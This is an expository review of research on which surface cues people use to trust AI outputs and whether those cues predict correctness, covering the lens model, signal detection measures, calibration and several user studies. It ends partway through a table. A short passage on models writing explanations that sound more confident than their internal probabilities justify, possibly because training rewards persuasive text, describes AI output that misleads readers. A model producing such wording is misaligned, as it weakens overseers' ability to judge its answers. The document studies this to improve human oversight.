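# Which surface cues people use to trust AI outputs, and whether those cues track correctness

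## How to test whether a cue tracks correctness

People often have to judge AI outputs that they cannot check. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it gives a firm, three-paragraph answer that cites two journal articles. The patient cannot run a trial and probably will not read the articles, so they decide whether to believe the answer based on what they can see. A radiologist looking at a coloured patch where a program found a tumour is in much the same position, as is a paid rater choosing the better of two answers about tax law.

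Anyone who must accept, reject or rate an AI output acts as its overseer. A cue is a visible feature of the output, such as confident wording or a list of references, that an overseer can use without checking the content. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring part of oversight as a search for cues that something has gone wrong. In its framework, monitoring succeeds only if informative cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. An overseer who notices a cue can therefore still fail by misinterpreting it.

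### Cue validity and cue use

Long before chatbots, the psychologist Egon Brunswik built the lens model, from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, to explain how people perceive things they can't access directly, such as the true size of a distant object. The model places cues, like a lens, between the criterion, which is the fact a person wants to know, and the person's judgment. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes each cue as having one link to the criterion and a separate link to the judgment. The strength of the first link is the cue's validity and the strength of the second is its use, and the two need not match.

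In an early use of the model in 1955, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Because Hammond also knew how strongly each feature correlated with the test scores and with the clinicians' estimates, he could tell how much of the error came from weak cues and how much from the way clinicians used them.

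For an AI output, the criterion is whether the output is correct. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies the lens model to AI systems in this way, with a system's actual trustworthiness on one side and its perceived trustworthiness on the other. An experiment that finds people prefer answers with citations therefore measures only cue use. Researchers can measure cue validity by counting how often cited and uncited answers are correct. They need both measures, preferably from the same set of answers, to tell whether people are wise to follow citations.

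The lens model equation puts the two sides together:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

To use it, a researcher fits two linear regressions on the same cues, one to predict the truth and one to predict the person's judgments. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) defines the terms as follows.

- r_a, "achievement", is the correlation between the person's judgments and the truth.
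- R_e is the multiple correlation of the cues with the truth, that is, how well the cues predict it when weighted in the best way.
- R_s is the multiple correlation of the cues with the person's judgments, and so measures how consistently the person applies a rule.
- G, "matching", is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 when the person weights the cues as the world does.
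- C is the correlation between the parts of truth and judgment that the two regressions leave unexplained.

C can differ from zero when the person uses information that the researcher did not code. For example, an overseer who spots a wrong date in an answer is using information that measures of tone and length don't capture, which would show up in C.

Suppose a researcher codes the tone, length and citations of several hundred answers, and finds that together these cues predict correctness with R_e = 0.40. The overseer is consistent (R_s = 0.90) but relies too much on tone (G = 0.50) and has no other knowledge (C = 0). Achievement, the correlation between the overseer's judgments and correctness, is then 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.18. Training the overseer to weight the cues correctly (G = 1) would double it to 0.36. Perfect consistency as well would raise it to 0.40, the limit for these cues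 alone. With the original values, a little knowledge beyond the cues (C = 0.10) would add 0.04.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected such figures from 78 papers covering 259 task environments. Average achievement was 0.55, with G at 0.81, R_e at 0.79, R_s at 0.80 and C at 0.05. The papers date from 1954 to 2006, so these averages give a sense of scale but don't predict results for chatbots. Consistency (R_s) and matching (G) had almost no correlation with how predictable the task was (R_e), at 0.08 and −0.01. People apply their rules about as consistently when the cues are poor as when they are good, so an overseer's consistency is not evidence that the cues track correctness. Matching was also worse in tasks with more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 with fewer), and a chatbot's answer can easily contain more than three.

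### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Researchers who study AI users often ask them how much they trust a system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, in which a person expects an agent to help with their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is what the person does with the output. Trust guides reliance, but workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect it. Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

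Current experiments also show a large gap between attitude and behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. Self-reports therefore explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared), which makes a questionnaire a poor substitute for observing what people do.

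Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define overreliance and underreliance case by case. Someone overrelies if they start out right, receive wrong advice and switch, and underrelies if they start out wrong, receive right advice and keep their original answer. They therefore require the experimenter to record the person's own answer before showing the advice. If a doctor and a program independently reach the same diagnosis, the doctor's final agreement doesn't show whether the doctor relied on the program.

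Their own experiment shows why trust and reliance should be measured separately. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answers. One group of 100 saw only the verdict, while another group of 99 also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. On a questionnaire, the two groups reported almost the same trust, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. But among people who were wrong at first, the share who took correct advice was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05) that the questionnaire alone would have missed.

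Trust can also be high for the wrong reason. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the system's real ability causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Polish and accuracy may well go together, since a rich developer can pay for both. But the user's trust is still unwarranted, because it would not change if somebody made the model worse and left the interface alone. Researchers can test for this by measuring trust, secretly degrading or improving the model, and measuring trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

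The two frameworks disagree about whether correlation is enough. In the lens model, interface polish has some validity as long as it correlates with accuracy. For Jacovi and colleagues, it is not enough that the same budget pays for both polish and accuracy. Both positions seem right for different purposes. A correlation is enough for deciding whether to rely on today's outputs, but it can disappear once developers learn to produce the cue with little effort, and researchers can't predict that from past outputs.

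Jacovi and colleagues also point out that a model that is right only half the time can still deserve trust on particular answers, if users can see which kinds of case it gets right. A credit-scoring model, for instance, might be reliable for one group of applicants and poor for another. A good cue helps users see that pattern, which is different from increasing their general faith in the system. The next set of measures separates these two effects.

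### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Signal detection theory began with people who had to pick out a faint signal from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. It needs two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. From these come two measures:

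d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z, also written Φ⁻¹, converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, is discrimination. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes it as the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of two bell curves, one for signal and one for noise. A person with a d′ of zero cannot tell signal from noise. The second measure, the criterion c, is acceptance bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a negative c for someone who accepts advice readily, whatever its quality, and a positive c for someone who tends to refuse it.

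Rates of 0% and 100% need correcting because z is infinite at both. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, an overseer who accepts all ten of ten right answers has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or 95%.

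Suppose an overseer accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Discrimination (d′) is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, and acceptance bias (c) is −0.55. After the developer gives the answers a friendlier tone, users report more trust, and the overseer accepts 90% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. d′ is practically unchanged at 0.58, while c has dropped to −0.99, so the friendlier tone has changed only acceptance bias. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 60%, d′ would have risen to 1.03, but users would still have reported more trust. A rise in trust or overall acceptance is therefore not evidence that a cue helped.

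Even behavioural measures can mislead experimenters about whether people can tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as an improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

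The same analysis changes the interpretation of the hotel-review experiment. The control group switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (the hit rate) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (the false-alarm rate). Schemmer and colleagues read the other 71.9%, when people held firm against wrong advice, as a sign that they could recognise it, but people resisted right advice almost as often. A rough calculation from these group averages puts d′ at about 0.04. With highlighting it rises to about 0.23, which is a real improvement if it holds up, though from a very low start.

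### Calibration and AUROC

Cues that come in degrees, such as a stated confidence of 70%, can be tested for calibration and AUROC, and a cue can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a cue is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers marked 70% are correct. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

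A system that attaches "90% sure" to every answer, and is right on 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence doesn't help an overseer decide which answers to doubt. A system that attaches 60% to every right answer and 55% to every wrong one is badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1, and an overseer who knew this pattern could catch every error. Lee and See draw a similar distinction for trust. They use "calibration" for how well trust matches a system's overall ability, and "resolution" for how well trust rises and falls as that ability varies.

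### Why the share of right answers matters

Suppose a cue, such as a citation, appears on 80% of a system's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.60 and its d′ is 0.59, regardless of how often the system is right. But the probability that a given answer with or without the cue is right depends heavily on the system's accuracy. The table compares 100 answers from a system that is usually right with 100 from one that is right half the time.

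| | 90 of 100 answers right | 50 of 100 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the cue | 72 | 40 |
| Wrong answers with the cue | 6 | 30 |
| Chance that an answer with the cue is right | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Right answers without the cue | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong answers without the cue | 4 | 20 |
| Chance that an answer without the cue is right | 81.8% | 33.3% |

With the weaker system, an overseer who accepts only answers that carry the cue makes 60 correct decisions out of 100 (40 right answers accepted and 20 wrong ones refused). Accepting everything would give 50, so the cue helps. With the stronger system, the same policy gives 76 correct decisions, while accepting everything gives 90, because the overseer refuses 18 right answers to stop 4 wrong ones. That can still be sensible where errors are dangerous, but only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times as bad as refusing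 a right one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, refusing answers that lack this cue is better than accepting everything only when fewer than two-thirds of all answers are right.

The correlation between the cue and correctness falls from 0.22 at 50% accuracy to 0.14 at 90%, even though the cue has not changed. Lens model figures from one setting may therefore not apply in another.

Experimenters still have good reasons to fix accuracy at 50%. Schemmer and colleagues had an AI with 86% accuracy, but each participant judged only 16 reviews, so an ordinary sample would have held about two errors. They instead chose eight reviews that the AI got right and eight that it got wrong. A balanced sample is also a fair measure of whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because accepting more answers does not in itself raise their score. If people who cannot tell the difference begin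 to accept 80% of all answers instead of 70%, they still make 50 correct decisions in 100 when the AI is right half the time. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the same change raises that number from 66 to 74.

It is a poor guide to what people should do with a real system. *Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who answers first and then sees advice, where p_H is the person's own accuracy and p_AI is the AI's:

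p_H·p_AI + p_H·(1−p_AI)·(1−F) + (1−p_H)·p_AI·H

The three terms cover the three ways a person can end up right: the person and the AI were both right, the person was right and resisted bad advice, or the person was wrong and took good advice. In the hotel-review study, the control group was right 55.5% of the time alone and 54% with the AI, while someone who always followed the AI would have been right 50% of the time. If the group kept the same switching rates but the AI had its true accuracy of 86%, the formula gives them about 65%, compared with 86% for someone who always followed it. The highlighting group would reach about 67%. Reluctance to switch that looked harmless in the laboratory would therefore lower accuracy by about 20 points in actual use. More generally, *Beyond AI advice* finds that readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt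 when it is less accurate.

Such a recalculation assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and that people would switch at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who see a wrong answer half the time have reason to be warier than people who see one in ten. Gaube and colleagues include long periods of passive monitoring among the tasks people are poorly suited to. Brunswik's remedy was representative design, in which people are tested on cases in the proportions that actually occur, but Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies citing Brunswik do not follow it. When an experiment uses a balanced sample, readers can still work out what its results would imply for a system that is usually right if it reports hit and false-alarm rates separately, but not if it reports only a single figure for accuracy or trust.

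## What people follow and what predicts a right answer

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured how well cues predicted correct answers and how much people relied on those cues, using the same AI outputs for both. In June 2025 they ran two trivia tournaments, one in person and one online, in which 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams competed alongside 16 AI agents.

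The game alternates between two types of question. In a tossup, a moderator reads out clues that get steadily easier, and any player, human or AI, can interrupt to answer. A team that answers correctly earns a bonus question in three parts. For each part, the humans first agree on their own answer. They then see their two AI teammates' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and give a final answer. Because the humans answered before seeing the AI answers, the researchers could count individual cases of overreliance and underreliance. The bonus questions produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

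The collaboration mostly worked. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the teams' own answers and 59.4% for those of a randomly chosen AI teammate. Some of that gain is because the question writers looked for questions that people and AI would get wrong in different ways.

Players knew nothing about the agents at first and learned by watching them. During tossups, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent heard a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting, and eight of the nine teams scored more points with muting than they would have without it. Teams also got better at choosing between two agents that disagreed, picking the right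 one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the later rounds.

### Features of the explanations

Track records help people choose which agent to believe, but they help little in deciding which of that agent's answers to doubt. Gor and colleagues looked for cues in the outputs themselves by coding 57 features of each explanation. Software computed 49 of them, such as length, hedging words and quotation marks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated the other eight, including how well the explanation reflected the question. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations the team chose.

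| Feature of the explanation | Accuracy in predicting whether the AI was right | Accuracy in predicting which explanation people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Question understanding (rated by GPT-4o) | 76% | 44–58% (range for all eight ratings) |
| Grounding in the question's clues (rated by GPT-4o) | 74% | same range |
| Coherent reasoning (rated by GPT-4o) | 72% | same range |
| Quotation marks | weak | 70% |
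| Similarity in meaning to the question | weak | 66% |
| Words shared with the question | weak | 63% |

Grounding, which means citing specific clues from the question, was the only feature among the top predictors of both which answers people followed and which answers were right, but it can't have predicted people's choices with more than 58% accuracy. It clearly mattered in some games. In one, the first agent gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while the second gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second agent's citation more because it came from the text of the question, and the team switched to that agent's answer, which was right.

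Quotation marks and words shared with the question may have attracted teams because they make a response look grounded in the question. A model that reasons from a clue will often quote it, but a model can also repeat the question's words and reason badly. The data can't show whether teams were looking for grounding.

### How much the percentages mean

Someone who called every AI answer right would have been correct about 59% of the time. GPT-4o's ratings of understanding beat that baseline by about 17 points, and its ratings of coherence by about 13. The baseline for predicting which of two explanations people chose is 50%, which quotation marks beat by 20 points, similarity by 16 and shared words by 13. The surface features therefore predicted people's choices about as strongly as GPT-4o's ratings predicted correctness.

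These margins may not hold for newer AI models. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and their accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a predictor with 76% accuracy does worse than assuming every answer is right. Stronger models may also write coherent explanations for their wrong answers, which would make coherence a less useful sign of correctness.

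Another problem with GPT-4o's ratings is that GPT-4o could often have worked out the answer itself. It was also a contestant, since one bonus agent was a single call to GPT-4o and another used it in three roles. A rater that knows the answer can see that an explanation for a wrong answer misses the point. The procedure that Gor and colleagues describe in their appendix didn't prevent this, for example by testing the ratings only on questions that GPT-4o got wrong. The 76% may therefore partly measure how often a second AI agreed with the first. If so, rating "understanding" partly meant checking the answer, and an overseer who can't check the answer can't use "understanding" as a cue.

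Another difference is that the test for correctness pooled answers to easy and hard questions, while the test for choices compared two explanations of the same question. If both agents explained themselves well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, a rating of understanding would predict correctness well overall but would not help a team choose between them on any one question.

Something like this probably happened in the tournament. When teams revised an answer after the agents disagreed, and someone had the right answer, the teams ended up right about 85% of the time. If GPT-4o's ratings had been good at identifying the right agent in a pair, they should also have predicted these mostly correct choices, but their predictions were close to chance. So the tournament doesn't show that teams overlooked useful information in the explanations.

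The result for quotation marks is also only a correlation. Teams chose among agents' answers, each explained in that agent's usual style, so quotation marks may have identified agents the teams had already learned to trust. A researcher who coded the teams' discussions from video attributed only 4.4% of revised answers to the explanations. With 57 features, about three would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Gor and colleagues say that only randomised changes to the explanations could show what caused people's choices.

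### When AI systems agree with each other

Teams followed agreement between their two agents far more often than they followed explanations. In 54.8% of revised answers, the team adopted an answer that both agents had given. The players' own knowledge accounted for another 35.0%, and confidence scores for only 2.2%. The agreement figure may overstate how often agreement was the reason for the change, because it counts every shared answer a team adopted, even if a player recognised the answer as soon as it appeared.

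Gor and colleagues report that these decisions were right 100% of the time, but also that teams gave up right answers more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on a wrong one. The paper's detailed figures resolve most of this apparent contradiction.

The 100% comes from how the researchers selected cases. They excluded any case in which the team's first answer and both AI agents' answers were all wrong, so a wrong answer shared by the agents could lower the score only if a team abandoned a right answer for it. According to the detailed figures, teams started with the right answer in 421 cases where the agents agreed with each other, and kept it every time. The figure above 10% appears to be the 12.9% (8 of 62) for cases in which neither agent gave the team's right answer. All 11 cases in which a team gave up a right answer came when the agents disagreed with each other.

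The 100% therefore doesn't measure how often agreed answers are right, but the paper's other figures allow a rough estimate. An agent was right 59.4% of the time on average, and at least one of the two was right 77.6% of the time, so both were right about 41% of the time and both wrong about 22%. Agreed answers were therefore right between 65% of the time, if every pair of wrong agents gave the same wrong answer, and 100% of the time, if no pair did.

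Agreement is less informative when systems tend to make the same mistakes. If the agents' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 16% of the time, not 22%. Some of the difference must come from questions hard for any system, but shared models may also have contributed, since six of the eight bonus agents the paper describes used GPT-4o or its smaller version. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, published by the organisers, describes a question about the painter René Magritte that people often answered correctly with "apple", while several AI systems gave wrong answers such as "skull". A single model can also repeat a mistake when it answers the same question several times.

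Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested how readers respond to such repeated answers. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After guessing, each person read one, two or three passages that said either the United Kingdom, the correct answer, or Germany, and then answered again. The researchers had generated the passages with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and edited them. Passages with the same answer were paraphrases of one another, so a second or third one added no new evidence.

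| Passages | Started wrong, switched to the right answer | Started right, switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) |
| Three that conflicted, following the majority | 27 of 38 (71.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

When the passages agreed, readers followed right and wrong answers at the same rate, so d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was zero. When the passages conflicted, readers were less willing to accept the majority answer, but d′ rose only to about 0.07. One participant felt confident in "Germany" because it had appeared in two of the three passages, even though the second was only a reworded copy of the first.

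These results come from small groups and a single question. The final question was also part of a comprehension test, so some people may have reported what the passages said without believing it. After statistical controls, people who read two conflicting passages scored higher on comprehension, and some said the differences had made them stop and think. Lee and colleagues found no such gain with three passages, perhaps because readers could go with the majority instead of reading closely.

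### When an AI agrees with the person

People can also treat an AI's agreement with their own answer as evidence that they are right. In the trivia tournament, underreliance was 3.9% overall, but 64.5% when one agent gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. The table shows the counts behind these rates, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Team wrong, an AI right: team kept a wrong answer | Team right: team gave up its answer |
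|---|---|---|
| At least one AI agreed with the team | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 3 of 604 (0.5%) |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 19 of 967 (2.0%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |

The 64.5% comes from only 31 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 79%. In the version Gor and colleagues published in July 2026, the figure is 60.7%, which would fit 17 of 28 cases. The totals in the table also add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions the paper reports, so all four rates are approximate.

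The contrast between 64.5% and 2.0% also exaggerates the effect of agreement. In 810 of the 967 cases without agreement, the team was unsure of its answer or had none, so it had little to give up. The difference is still very large among teams that were confident and wrong, of which 81.0% (17 of 21) kept their answer when an agent agreed with them, compared with 8.3% (13 of 157) when neither agent did.

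Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a team can't know in advance that it is in one of the 31 cases where the shared answer is wrong. It sees only that one agent agrees with it and the other does not. By the table's counts, a team was right and had at least one agent on its side 604 times, and both agents can have agreed with it in at most 421 of those. The team was therefore right in at least 183 split cases, which is at least 86% of splits, leaving aside those where nobody was right.

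A team that always kept its own answer in a split would have made 31 errors. The real teams made 23, wrongly keeping 20 answers and wrongly giving up 3. Agreement with their own answer was a good cue in this tournament, and teams did slightly better than if they had always followed it. Still, the 20 answers they wrongly kept made up about half of all underreliance.

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, which the researchers had randomly assigned to agree or disagree with their choice, so agreement was unrelated to correctness. People changed their answer in 45.7% of trials where the AI disagreed and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while disagreement lowered it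 by 0.09.

The small average drop combines two opposite changes. People who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed became 0.36 points less confident, while people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Participants didn't know that the AI's agreement was random, and it is reasonable to feel more confident when a usually reliable adviser agrees. The gap between agreement and disagreement therefore may not be confirmation bias, which is how Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret it. The experiment still shows that people rely heavily on agreement even when it carries no information. It can't show whether people's answers got better or worse, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

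Agreement can also discourage people from checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely once they agreed with its conclusion. In a study that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review, pathologists who had misjudged how much of a sample was tumour became more attached to their estimate when an AI repeated it.

People who are more confident in their first answer are also less likely to switch when an AI disagrees. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 such disagreements involving 27 people and found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were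 right, so confident people being right more often doesn't fully explain the effect.

### Trust and the quality of retrieved answers

People who don't already know the answer have to judge a response in other ways. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes an answer from them. They created a better and a worse response to each of 30 queries. The better response drew on relevant passages that covered the topic well, while the worse one drew on passages that covered only one aspect, or on the model's memory alone. Crowd workers rated on a five-point scale which of the two they trusted more.

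Workers trusted the better response more in only 84 of 300 comparisons (28%). They could also trust both responses equally, so this figure should not be compared with a 50% chance rate. Their comments show that many preferred the worse response when it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and that specific examples made a response seem trustworthy whether or not the examples were accurate. Some workers relied on what they already knew about the topic.

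The researchers then showed the same pairs again with explanations of where each response came from or what it left out. Workers now trusted the better response more often, in 165 of 300 comparisons. In 69 cases, they switched their preference from the worse response to the better one.

The explanations made the choice much easier, however. They were always truthful, and workers could read in them that a response had no traceable origin or might miss important points. A real system would first have to detect those faults in its own answers. Workers still did not favour the better response in 135 of the 300 comparisons. The sample was also narrow, with 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the comparisons.

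Łajewska and Balog defined a response's quality by the material it was based on, not by whether its claims were true. An answer written from a model's memory can be correct, and some of their queries, such as one asking for the best Marvel film, have no correct answer. A worker who trusted the "worse" response was therefore not always making a mistake.

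## Confident wording, hedges and confidence scores

Language models compute a probability for every word they write, so developers can often estimate a model's confidence in an answer. Chatbot users seldom see that estimate. They see an unqualified statement, a hedge such as "probably" or, in some products, a percentage or shaded words. Confidence scores rarely swayed the trivia players, but those players could compare two AI answers and knew a lot themselves. Someone reading a single answer on an unfamiliar subject has little besides its wording to judge it by.

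### How much of a model's confidence reaches the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, on multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. For the exam questions, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For the trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

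In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, each with the model's answer and an explanation in the model's default wording. They then estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

The researchers scored both sets of estimates for discrimination, using AUROC, and for calibration, using expected calibration error (ECE). To compute ECE, they sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

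ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If readers assign 80% confidence to every answer and 60% of the answers are right, the ECE is 0.20.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE of readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE of readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
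| AUROC of the model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC of readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC of readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between model and reader the calibration gap, and the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap. With default wording, the discrimination gap was large for all three models. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four, while readers' confidence was higher for it about six times in ten. Readers who rated themselves knowledgeable about an exam topic did no better than the rest.

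The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked roughly equal numbers from each level of model confidence, which brought in many hard questions. The small GPT-4o was right on 85% of a general sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who knew roughly how accurate it usually was would have looked overconfident. Question selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right on 51% of the full exam set and 50% of the selected questions. Its readers had the largest calibration error, mostly because they gave high ratings to wrong answers.

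Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model's own probabilities justify. Training on human ratings may reward explanations that people find convincing. The model also writes its explanation after giving an answer, and the most probable text to follow an answer may be an argument for it.

### Changing the wording and the length

A second experiment, with 179 people, tested whether different wording would help. For each question, the researchers had the model write nine versions of its explanation, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest contained only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

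People's ratings closely followed the wording. For all three models, they rated "sure" answers highest, "somewhat sure" answers lower, and "not sure" answers lowest. But the researchers had deliberately assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence, so it carried no information about which answers were right.

Length had a similar effect. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. Longer explanations therefore shifted acceptance bias, but they did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

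The researchers then used the same ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two confidence thresholds (65% and 75% for GPT-3.5). They kept a rating only if the reader had seen "not sure" on an answer below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" on an answer between the two, or "sure" on an answer above the upper threshold. Among these ratings, readers' AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Matched wording closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2.

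Those gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they were analysing. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for default wording. But participants had no reason to learn that the hedges were informative, since most of what they saw was mismatched. People who used a system with reliable hedges for weeks might learn to interpret them better.

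The hedged versions also differed in substance, because the model had been told to explain why it was unsure. Many gave reasons for doubt, and at least one ended by endorsing a different answer. A further experiment with 81 people partly addressed this by having the models rewrite their default explanations in a more or less confident tone. The results were similar, with AUROCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

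Matched wording helped readers see more clearly which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the exam experiments, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers did not know a better answer, and the experiment gave them no way to find one. An overseer who can look up a doubtful answer, or pass it to a specialist, could benefit more from the same hedge.

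All the hedges in these experiments used the first person, which may have strengthened their effect. Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the system when it was wrong more than an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty. Many chatbot caveats are impersonal, such as "further research may be required", so readers may give them less weight than Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest. Lower reliance on wrong answers could also mean that people became less willing to accept answers in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

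### Whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers and colleagues chose the hedges for their models. The hedges that models produce on their own may or may not track correctness. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured this by scoring how confident models' answers would sound to a human reader. They collected people's ratings of thousands of hedged sentences, from 0 for no confidence to 100 for complete confidence, trained a small program to predict the ratings, and ran it on models' answers to factual questions. The AUROC of these scores directly measures the cue validity of wording, meaning how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

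The table gives results for SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. The first column of figures is for models given only the question, the second is for models also told to hedge when uncertain, and the third is for models that gave a numerical confidence score.

| Model | Default wording | Told to hedge | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
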